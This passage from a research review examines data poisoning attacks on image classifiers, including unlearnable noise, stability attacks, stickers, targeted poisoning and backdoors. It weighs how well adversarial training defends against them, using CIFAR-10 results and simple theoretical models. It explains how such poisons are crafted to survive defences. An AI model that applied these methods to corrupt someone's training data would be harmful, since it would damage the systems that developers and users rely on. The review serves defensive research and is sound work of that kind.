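| 16 | 67.94 | 67.36 | 52.54 | 44.25 |
| 32 | 34.50 | 32.53 | 29.38 | 27.83 |

At a radius of 16, half the attacker's, the poison lowers clean accuracy by only 0.6 points. So the reply works, but the poisoned network's accuracy is still only 67.36 percent, 27 points below the 94.60 percent that ordinary training achieves on clean data. Adversarial training accounts for nearly all of that gap. A developer who raised the radius to 32 to meet the theorem's condition would get 32.53 percent, 24 points less than with a radius of 8, where the poison causes most of the drop in accuracy.

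### Robust unlearnable examples

Fu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, also needed a poison radius above the training radius, but a smaller one. They started from error-minimising noise, which lowers the loss on each training image until the network has almost nothing left to learn from it. Adversarial training defeats this noise by searching around the image for a point where the loss is still high. Fu and colleagues therefore looked for noise that keeps the loss low even after that search:

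$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\|\delta_i^u\|\le r_p}\;\max_{\|\delta_i^a\|\le r_t}\; L(\theta,\,x_i+\delta_i^u+\delta_i^a,\,y_i)$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the parameters of a network that the attacker trains to make the noise, $\delta_i^u$ is the noise, and $\delta_i^a$ is the change that the developer's search will later add. The attacker approximates both $\delta_i^u$ and $\delta_i^a$ with PGD, taking steps that lower the loss for $\delta_i^u$ and raise it for $\delta_i^a$. Ordinary data augmentation, such as random crops, still ruined the noise's effect, so Fu and colleagues averaged the loss over random transformations of each image while making the noise.

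Fu and colleagues arrived at the distance argument themselves while trying to defeat the defence. If the poison radius $r_p$ is no larger than $r_t$, the search can choose $\delta_i^a = -\delta_i^u$ and undo the noise, so they made $r_p$ larger than $r_t$.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested this noise and their own improved version in *Stable Unlearnable Example*. The table gives clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent, with the poison radius fixed at 8.

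| Training radius | No poison | Error-minimising noise | Fu and colleagues' noise | Liu and colleagues' noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 94.66 | 13.20 | 15.18 | 13.00 |
| 1 | 93.74 | 22.08 | 14.28 | 12.16 |
| 2 | 92.37 | 71.43 | 25.41 | 11.49 |
| 3 | 90.90 | 87.71 | 30.85 | 20.91 |
| 4 | 89.51 | 88.62 | 48.16 | 31.92 |

At a training radius of 4, adversarial training removes nearly all the damage from plain error-minimising noise, but accuracy still falls by 41 and 58 points with the two newer kinds. The newer kinds also worked on a harder dataset, 100 classes of ImageNet, where accuracy at the same radius fell from 66.62 percent to 41.66 percent with Fu and colleagues' noise and to 37.82 percent with the improved version.

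Liu and colleagues also found that Fu and colleagues' method depends on adversarial training of the noise-making network. In a separate CIFAR-10 comparison, the full method lowered accuracy to 46.72 percent, but accuracy stayed at 88.28 percent without that training. Keeping the training but leaving the worst-case search out of the noise updates made the attack stronger, lowering accuracy to 37.90 percent. Replacing the search with random changes lowered accuracy to 30.26 percent and cut the time to poison CIFAR-10 from 22 hours to 6. These results agree with Wang and colleagues' finding that the attacker needs a robust network.

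Neither attack meets the theorem's condition, because the training radii in the table stop at half the attacker's radius. Tao and colleagues ran Fu and colleagues' code with a training radius of 8, equal to the attacker's. The poison then no longer reduced clean accuracy, which was 85.63 percent, compared with 82.17 percent for adversarial training without poison.

Here a larger radius is well worth the lost accuracy. In the 2026 experiments by Zhu and colleagues, raising the radius from 4 to 8 on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 images lowered accuracy by 4.7 points, while the attack at a radius of 4 lowered it by 41. But the developer has to choose a radius without knowing the attacker's. An attacker who expects a training radius of 8 can use a larger one, and the main drawback is that the noise becomes easier to see. Wang and colleagues maintain that even noise of 32 levels, an eighth of the brightness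 range, doesn't obscure what a picture shows.

### Better clean accuracy, worse robustness

At equal radii, Fu and colleagues' noise lowered robust accuracy from 46.99 to 33.09 percent, even as clean accuracy rose. Tao and colleagues had designed their own attack to do this, which they call a stability attack.

The attacker first trains a network adversarially for ten passes through the data, at a radius of 2. The attacker then changes each training image by at most 8 levels to make this slightly robust network as confident as possible of the correct label, so the poisoned images look easier to it than the originals. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs, after the developer trains adversarially on the poisoned images at a radius of 8. Robust accuracy is measured with AutoAttack, which combines several attacks and gives a more reliable estimate than PGD alone.

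| Data | Clean accuracy, no poison | Clean accuracy, poisoned | Robust accuracy, no poison | Robust accuracy, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.17 | 88.07 | 46.99 | 35.44 |
| SVHN | 93.95 | 96.06 | 50.50 | 35.43 |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.15 | 62.22 | 24.30 | 18.74 |
| TinyImageNet | 49.34 | 55.92 | 18.54 | 12.53 |

Clean accuracy rose on all four data sets, so the guarantee held. But developers usually train adversarially to get robust accuracy, and this attack removed between a fifth and a third of it. Tao and colleagues point out that the higher clean accuracy makes the attack more dangerous, because it encourages people to deploy the model.

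### A model with one strong feature and many weak ones

To explain the result, Tao and colleagues used nearly the same artificial problem as in their 2021 paper. With a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$, the strong feature and the $d$ weak ones are

$$x_1 \sim \mathcal N(y,\,\sigma^2), \qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal N(\eta y,\,\sigma^2)$$

Here $\eta$ is again much smaller than 1. Tao and colleagues call the strong feature robust and the weak ones non-robust, because small changes can reverse the weak ones.

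The best ordinary classifier, which uses all the features, can be extremely vulnerable to test-time changes. By Tao and colleagues' formulas, its robust accuracy is less than 1 percent when $\sigma$ = 1/3, there are $3/\eta^2$ weak features and the changes can be as large as $2\eta$. Under the same conditions, a classifier that uses only the strong feature has more than 99 percent robust accuracy.

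Adversarial training normally drops the weak features, because their averages are smaller than the training radius. The attacker can defeat this by adding $r_p$ to every feature in the direction of the correct label, so that the weak features average $\eta + r_p$. Training at the conventional radius, $r_t = r_p$, then subtracts exactly what the attacker added:

$$(\eta + r_p) - r_t = \eta$$

The weak features get back the weight they would have had in ordinary training on clean data. Tao and colleagues prove that the best robust linear classifier on this poisoned data is the ordinary, brittle one. If the attacker pushes the features the other way, towards the wrong class, adversarial training drops the weak ones and the attack fails. In Tao and colleagues' experiments, Fowl and colleagues' attack, which pushes images away from their own class, lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less than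 a percentage point.

The developer has to subtract at least $r_p + \eta$ to remove the weak features. The table gives an example with $\sigma$ = 1, 10,000 weak features, $\eta$ = 0.01 and $r_p$ = 0.02. Accuracy is in percent, and robust accuracy is measured under test-time changes of up to 0.02.

| Training data | Training radius | Weight of each weak feature | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
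|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.02 | 0 | 84.1 | 83.6 |
| Poisoned | 0.02 | 0.010 | 92.1 | 49.4 |
| Poisoned | 0.025 | 0.005 | 91.0 | 66.5 |
| Poisoned | 0.03 | 0 | 84.1 | 83.6 |
| Poisoned | 0.04 | 0 | 84.1 | 83.6 |

The second row reproduces the pattern from the image experiments, with higher clean accuracy and much lower robust accuracy than in the first.

Tao and colleagues also tested this explanation on CIFAR-10. They used the poisoned network to add small misleading changes to the images, relabelled each image with the class it now resembled to that network, and trained a new network on the result. To a person every label was wrong, so the new network could learn only from the brittle cues that the poisoned network relied on. It classified 56.77 percent of clean test images correctly. When they repeated the test with a network adversarially trained on clean data, the figure was 27.46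 percent. Adversarial training on the poisoned data had therefore left in many more of the brittle cues that it usually removes.

### Doubling the radius

In real data nobody knows $\eta$, but twice the attacker's radius is always enough to extend the guarantee to robust accuracy. Suppose the attacker has moved an image $x$ to $x'$, at most $r$ away. Any input within $r$ of the original is then at most $2r$ from the poisoned version, since the two distances can at worst add up. A search of radius $2r$ around the poisoned image therefore covers every change of up to $r$ to the original:

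$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le r} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y) \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta\|\le 2r} L(\theta,\, x'+\delta,\, y)$$

Averaging over the training set shows that a low worst-case loss at radius $2r$ on the poisoned data implies a low worst-case loss at radius $r$ on the originals, for any data and any attack within radius $r$. But this is again only an upper limit. The loss on the poisoned data can be large, especially if radius $2r$ makes training much harder, and a model can then have poor robust accuracy without violating the inequality.

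In practice, the best training radius was less than double the poison radius. For a poison radius of 8 on CIFAR-10, Tao and colleagues got the highest robust accuracy from ordinary PGD training and from MART at a radius of 14, and from TRADES at 12. PGD training at 14 gave 80.00 percent clean accuracy and 48.63 percent robust accuracy. Compared with training on clean data at the usual radius, robust accuracy was slightly higher and clean accuracy was 2 points lower. Compared with training on the same poisoned data at a radius of 8, robust accuracy was 13 points higher but clean accuracy was 8 points lower, so a developer who cared only about clean accuracy would do better to keep the radius at 8.

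A loss of two points may seem small for such a large radius, given that Wang and colleagues' accuracy on clean data dropped from 85.14 to 67.94 percent when the radius rose from 8 to 16. The artificial problem suggests that part of the larger radius only cancels the poison, because the attacker has strengthened the same features that adversarial training weakens. If an attack didn't strengthen those features, the developer would lose more accuracy. Finding the right radius also means running an already slow training procedure several times.

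Increasing the training radius is a less convincing remedy for entangled features. Once the training radius equals the attacker's, the search already covers the original image, and widening it only raises the upper limit on the clean loss. In the example on the line, a wider search makes the two search regions overlap even more. Wen and colleagues report that their attack also works against larger training radii, other network designs and defences adapted to it.

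### Evidence from 2026

Zhu and colleagues' 2026 experiments on CIFAR-10, with both radii at 8, show both outcomes. Two kinds of poison that other researchers had designed to survive adversarial training did not lower clean accuracy, which suggests that some such attacks work only if the developer chooses too small a radius.

However, the most damaging of the ten perturbations in their main comparison still lowered accuracy by 14.5 points, slightly more than Wen and colleagues' 2023 attack. Matching the attacker's radius therefore doesn't ensure that the remaining damage is small.

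## Small poisoned shares under adversarial training

Few experiments measure how much a few percent of poisoned data reduces the clean accuracy of an adversarially trained model. Wang and colleagues varied the share of perturbed images under adversarial training, but the smallest share they tried was 20 percent. *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2023) used shares as low as 0.5 percent, but mainly to make a model misclassify one chosen image. These results are too sparse to show how clean accuracy changes under adversarial training as the poisoned share rises from 0 to 10 percent.

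### Why the guarantee doesn't cover wrong labels

The guarantee for adversarial training applies only when the search can recover the original image with its correct label. It therefore does not cover mislabelled examples, or invented examples, which have no original.

A weaker limit does survive. Let $V$ be the average worst-case loss on the whole mixture, and $V_{clean}$ and $V_{poison}$ the averages on its two parts. Since losses are never negative,

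$$V = (1-p)\,V_{clean} + p\,V_{poison} \;\ge\; (1-p)\,V_{clean}$$

so the loss on the clean examples can't exceed $V/(1-p)$. With 3 percent poison and a $V$ of 0.20, it is at most 0.206. But the same argument works for ordinary training, where $V$ is usually smaller because the program doesn't worsen the examples first. Adversarial training therefore adds nothing to this limit, which also covers only the training examples.

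### One wrong label on a line

Suppose inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the correct class is positive above 0 and negative below it. The clean training examples lie at −0.9, −0.7 and so on up to 0.9. An attacker adds one example at 0.6 and labels it negative. The table shows the result if training finds the rule with the fewest worst-case errors on this data and lets the wrong label affect as few inputs as possible.

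| Training radius | Region around the wrong label | Worst-case errors | Inputs misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 0.6 only | 0 | almost none |
| 0.02 | 0.58 to 0.62 | 0 | 2% |
| 0.04 | 0.56 to 0.64 | 0 | 4% |
| 0.08 | 0.52 to 0.68 | 1 | none |

In the second and third rows, adversarial training applies the wrong label to the whole region, so a larger radius does more harm. In the last row, the region overlaps those of the clean examples at 0.5 and 0.7. Fitting the wrong label would cause two worst-case errors, while ignoring it causes only one, so the best rule ignores it. Adversarial training can therefore increase the harm from an isolated wrong label but override one that has enough clean neighbours.

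Mislabelled photographs are probably isolated. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from 2019 that classified all its training images correctly, even under attack, could hardly have done so if the regions around images of different classes often overlapped. But the line exaggerates the harm to clean accuracy. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and a new photograph will almost never match a training photograph to within 8 brightness levels on all of them. The enforced region therefore contains hardly any test images, so any lost accuracy must come mostly from how the wrong label changes the network's outputs outside that region, which can't be predicted from this argument.

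Tao and colleagues mention a study led by Zhu on how adversarial training affects the detection of wrong labels. They also mention one led by Zhang, which found that deliberately adding wrong labels may reduce robust overfitting, where robust accuracy on test images peaks and then falls as training continues. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (Granziol, 2026) cites two later studies that use adversarial training against poisoned labels, by Hallaji and co-workers (2023) and by Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025). None of these brief descriptions includes a damage curve, and Zhang and colleagues left label flips under adversarial training to future work.

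### Perturbed shares from 20 percent upwards

Wang and colleagues picked images at random from the CIFAR-10 training set, perturbed them by up to 32 brightness levels, and trained ResNet-18 adversarially at a radius of 8. They also trained it on only the remaining clean images, which is equivalent to deleting the poisoned ones. The table shows clean accuracy in percent. They report results for ordinary training only on the clean and fully perturbed sets.

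| Share perturbed | Ordinary training | Adversarial training, poison kept | Adversarial training, poison removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.60 | 85.14 | n/a |
| 20% | n/a | 84.69 | 84.05 |
| 40% | n/a | 84.25 | 82.61 |
| 60% | n/a | 82.57 | 79.03 |
| 80% | n/a | 80.57 | 73.98 |
| 100% | 13.12 | 56.52 | n/a |

Perturbing 20 percent of the training images lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy by 0.45 points, and perturbing 80 percent lowered it by 4.57. Raising the share from 80 to 100 percent lowered accuracy by another 24 points. Accuracy collapses in much the same pattern under ordinary training.

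Wang and colleagues found that removing the poisoned images lowered the network's accuracy at every share they tested. With 80 percent of the data poisoned, a perfect filter would have lowered clean accuracy by another 6.6 points and robust accuracy from 37.92 to 35.15 percent. The poisoned images are perturbed but correctly labelled, and they still show real cars and dogs, so the network can learn something from them as long as it also sees clean images. This wouldn't be true of mislabelled images. It also isn't true when all the data are poisoned, since training on that set gave 17 points less accuracy than training on a fifth of the clean images.

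If the loss below 20 percent were proportional to the share of perturbed images, perturbing 3 percent would lower accuracy by about 0.07 points, or seven of the 10,000 test images. But this estimate assumes proportionality, which a damage curve is supposed to test. Wang and colleagues also don't report how much accuracy varied between runs, so even the 0.45-point loss may be partly due to chance.

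Adversarial training may well reduce accuracy more than the poison does here, as with Fowl and colleagues' attack on partly clean data. With 20 percent of the images perturbed, an ordinarily trained network would have to lose about 10 points of clean accuracy before adversarial training did better. Wang and colleagues didn't measure that loss.

Wen and colleagues report that their entangled-features attack also works when it covers only part of the training set, though their abstract gives no shares or losses. Poisoning every image did as much damage as discarding 83 percent of the data, which allows a rough estimate for smaller shares. If a poisoned image were always 17 percent as useful as a clean one, perturbing 20 percent of the images would be like discarding about 17 percent of them. Based on Wang and colleagues' removal figures, that would lower accuracy by about 0.9 points, and perturbing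 3 percent would lower it by 0.14 points. The real loss could be larger, because a misleading image can do more harm than a missing one.

### Stickers on 3 percent of the pixels

Zhang and colleagues tried to lower overall accuracy by adding small visible stickers to training images. Each sticker is a square covering 3 percent of the image, or about 31 of a CIFAR-10 image's 1,024 pixels. In their main experiment every training image had a sticker, so the poison share was 100 percent, not 3 percent.

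As with the single-pixel attack, the distance argument doesn't apply to stickers, because the pixels under them can change by any amount. To make the stickers, the attacker alternates between training a network on the marked images and adjusting the stickers to lower the network's loss, making them an easy cue to the correct class. The table shows clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent, alongside results for Fu and colleagues' robust noise with a poison radius of 8.

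| Training radius | No poison | Stickers | Fu and colleagues' noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 88.78 | 70.30 | 51.42 |
| 8 | 81.45 | 63.69 | 83.68 |
| 12 | 72.26 | 66.02 | 74.08 |
| 16 | 62.01 | 60.40 | 63.58 |

At a radius of 8, the stickers still lower accuracy by about 18 points, while Fu and colleagues' noise does not reduce clean accuracy, as in Tao and colleagues' test. Raising the radius to 16 almost removes the damage from the stickers, but only because a network trained at that radius does badly on clean data too. For these figures, Zhang and colleagues used the best accuracy reached during training, because accuracy could collapse later in the run. Using the later accuracy would have made the poison look stronger than it is against a developer who stops training early.

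They then put stickers on only part of the training set, adversarially trained five networks for each share at a radius of 8, and plotted the median clean accuracy. They conclude that stickers on a portion of the images are enough to lower it. In their discussion, they don't say how much accuracy the networks lost at any particular share, or compare the result with deleting the marked images. Their discussion supports the claim that partial poisoning can do harm, but it doesn't show how much harm comes from poisoning a few percent of the images.

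### A few percent aimed at one image

The other half of Zhang and colleagues' study uses small poisoned shares, but the attacker tries to make the model misclassify one chosen test image without changing its other predictions. The percentages in this half are success rates on that image, not losses of accuracy.

The attack builds on Witches' Brew, an earlier gradient-based method. The attacker computes how a network's parameters would have to move to give the target image the wrong label, then alters some correctly labelled training images so that learning from them moves the parameters in nearly the same direction. Witches' Brew computes these directions in an ordinary network, whereas Zhang and colleagues used an adversarially trained one. They also pushed the loss on each poisoned image as high as possible, so that the developer's search would have less room to change it further.

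An attacker who expected adversarial training perturbed 4 percent of the CIFAR-10 training images by up to 16 brightness levels, and the developer trained adversarially at a radius of 2. Across ten targets, with four ResNet-18 networks for each, the attack succeeded in 62.5 percent of cases. Witches' Brew, which wasn't designed for adversarial training, never succeeded under the same conditions, although it worked 95 percent of the time against ordinary training. The first attack's poison transferred poorly to other network designs, and VGG-11 never misclassified an unaltered target.

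Zhang and colleagues also compared overall test accuracy with and without this poison, and the two curves were almost indistinguishable throughout training. This is close to a direct measurement of how much accuracy falls at 4 percent poison under adversarial training, and the drop was roughly zero. But the attacker was trying to keep accuracy unchanged, so the result doesn't show what an attacker trying to lower it could do with the same images.

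The poisoned share is also larger when measured against the affected class, because all the poisoned images came from a single class. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so 4 percent of the full set is 2,000 images, or 40 percent of that class. On TinyImageNet, the attack succeeded 97.5 percent of the time with 0.5 percent of the set poisoned, but those 500 images were every training image in the class. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models with more classes are easier to poison, but the difference may instead come from perturbing the whole class.

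The length of training mattered as much as the share. With one poisoned set making up 1 percent of the training data, the attack failed in all eight runs of 40 passes through the data, but succeeded in 62.5 percent of runs of 60 passes and in every run of 80. The longer runs also showed robust overfitting. A developer who stops training when robust accuracy peaks may therefore avoid this attack without detecting any poison.

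### Training against simulated poison

In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) create poisoned examples during training and teach the network to resist their effect, instead of training it against altered test inputs.

One of the attacks Geiping and colleagues studied relies on feature collisions. To make a network label a particular dog as a frog, the attacker perturbs pictures of frogs until the network's internal features for them nearly match its features for the dog. A network that learns to label those pictures as frogs then tends to label the dog as a frog too. When Geiping and colleagues plotted these features, the poisoned images gathered around the target in the undefended network but mostly didn't in the defended one. This is good evidence that the defence interferes with how the attack works. But the attack causes targeted errors, so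 the result doesn't show how much clean accuracy the defence would preserve under an indiscriminate attack.

Standard adversarial training can also stop some backdoors. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Backdoor Attacks* reports that the usual kinds of perturbation work only against certain trigger patterns, and that both type and size matter. According to Tao and colleagues, a group led by Gao concluded that backdoors fail once the training radius exceeds the size of the trigger. The contradiction argument suggests why. If the trigger is faint enough, the developer's search can add it to clean images, because doing so raises the loss. The network then trains on images that have both the trigger and the correct label, which contradict the backdoor. A bright white patch lies outside the search region, so the search never produces correctly labeled images that contain it.

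### The trade-off in Granziol's model

Granziol analyses backdoors in kernel ridge regression, which predicts the output for a new input from its similarity to each training example. He uses it as an exact model of very wide neural networks. Suppose a share $p$ of the training examples are near-copies of the triggered input, all with the attacker's label. For the most common measure of similarity, the poison shifts the model's output on the triggered input by a fraction of roughly

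$$\frac{p}{\lambda + p}$$

of the attacker's label value, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the model simple. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, poisoning 1 percent of the data achieves half of the maximum shift and 3 percent achieves three quarters. The curve flattens, but it describes the strength of the backdoor and not the loss of clean accuracy.

His defence adds a different penalty to the training loss, proportional to the squared gradient of the loss with respect to the input:

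$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\,\text{average of}\;\|\nabla_x L\|^2$$

Penalising the squared gradient of the loss with respect to the input makes the model less sensitive to any small change in the input, including the trigger. Adversarial training has a similar effect. For a small radius $r_t$, measured as the total change to an input, the worst-case loss is approximately $L + r_t\,\|\nabla_x L\|$, so adversarial training penalises the same gradient without squaring it. Granziol tested only the squared penalty, and his results may not carry over to adversarial training with a full search at radius 8.

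Granziol proves that a larger $\kappa$ always reduces the number of independent patterns the kernel model can fit and worsens its fit to the training data. He calls this an unavoidable trade-off between safety and efficacy. However, the theorem covers only the fit to training data, and a model that fits its training data less closely can sometimes do better on new data. The evidence that the penalty lowers test accuracy comes from his experiments.

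In one of these, he trained a 110-layer network on data that was 2 percent poisoned, using a small L-shaped trigger. The attacker in this setting has access to the training pipeline. Backdoor success is how often the trigger produces the attacker's class, and all results are in percent.

| Penalty $\kappa$ | Clean accuracy, 90 passes | Backdoor success, 90 passes | Clean accuracy, 450 passes | Backdoor success, 450 passes |
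|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.85 | 82.10 | 84.19 | 88.18 |
| 30,000 | 79.18 | 71.96 | 82.28 | 81.99 |
| 100,000 | 75.17 | 6.63 | 79.05 | 70.68 |

After 90 passes, the strongest penalty nearly eliminated the backdoor but left clean accuracy 5.7 points lower than the weakest penalty did. Training five times as long recovered 3.9 of those points but brought the backdoor back.

Granziol concludes that longer training can improve the trade-off, but his figures support this only weakly. The network with $\kappa$ = 30,000 and 90 passes and the one with $\kappa$ = 100,000 and 450 passes have nearly the same accuracy and backdoor success, so the extra training brought almost no benefit there. At a backdoor success of about 82 percent, longer training did raise accuracy by 1.4 points. The comparison also has no unpoisoned networks with the same penalties, so it can't measure how much the 2 percent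 of poison itself reduced clean accuracy.

### The figures of 27, 22 and 15–20 percent

*Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models* (Kure, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) reports in its abstract that poisoning lowered accuracy by up to 27 percent on CIFAR-10 and 22 percent on insurance claims, and that defences including adversarial training restored an average of 15–20 percent. The losses are percentage-point differences between ordinary models trained on clean data and on poisoned data. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 92.3 to 65.1 percent, and that of a random forest that detects fraudulent claims fell from 97.2 to 74.5 percent.

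The poison share for the images is uncertain. Kure and colleagues describe swapping 500 images between the cat and dog classes and flipping 5 percent of labels. The poison made up about 2 percent of the training set if the flips affected only cats and dogs, or about 6 percent if they affected every class. Either way, a 27-point loss in accuracy would be extraordinary for such simple changes. When Lu and colleagues added flipped labels at a share of 2.9 percent, ResNet-18 lost 0.16 points.

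Most of the poisoned model's 3,490 errors were also on images of things other than cats and dogs, although Kure and colleagues attribute the damage largely to confusion between those two classes. Cats and dogs make up 2,000 of the 10,000 test images. The paper reports F1 scores of 0.58 for cats and 0.55 for dogs. The score for cats combines the share of cats that the model finds with the share of its "cat" answers that are right, and the score for dogs works the same way. With those scores, the model can have misclassified at most about 1,210 cat and dog images. It must therefore have misclassified at least 28 percent of the images in the other eight classes, compared with at most 10 percent before poisoning. Mislabelled cats and dogs wouldn't obviously cause that, and Kure and colleagues don't explain it.

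The insurance figures reported by Kure and colleagues are inconsistent. After poisoning, the model reportedly caught 47 percent of fraudulent claims and wrongly flagged 2.8 percent of legitimate ones. With those rates, an overall accuracy of 74.5 percent would require about 45 percent of claims to be fraudulent, and 93 percent of flagged claims would be real fraud. The reported share is 38 percent, which would instead imply that about 3.5 percent of claims are fraudulent and that overall accuracy is about 95 percent. The poison may well have damaged fraud detection, but the 22-point loss of accuracy is the figure least consistent with the others.

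The claimed recovery has even less support, because the results only compare clean models with poisoned ones and include no experiment with any defence. Standard adversarial training wouldn't work on the insurance model, because the search for adversarial examples needs gradients and a random forest has none. The 15–20 percent recovery claimed in the abstract is also for anomaly detection and adversarial training combined, so even if it were sound, it wouldn't show what adversarial training achieves alone.
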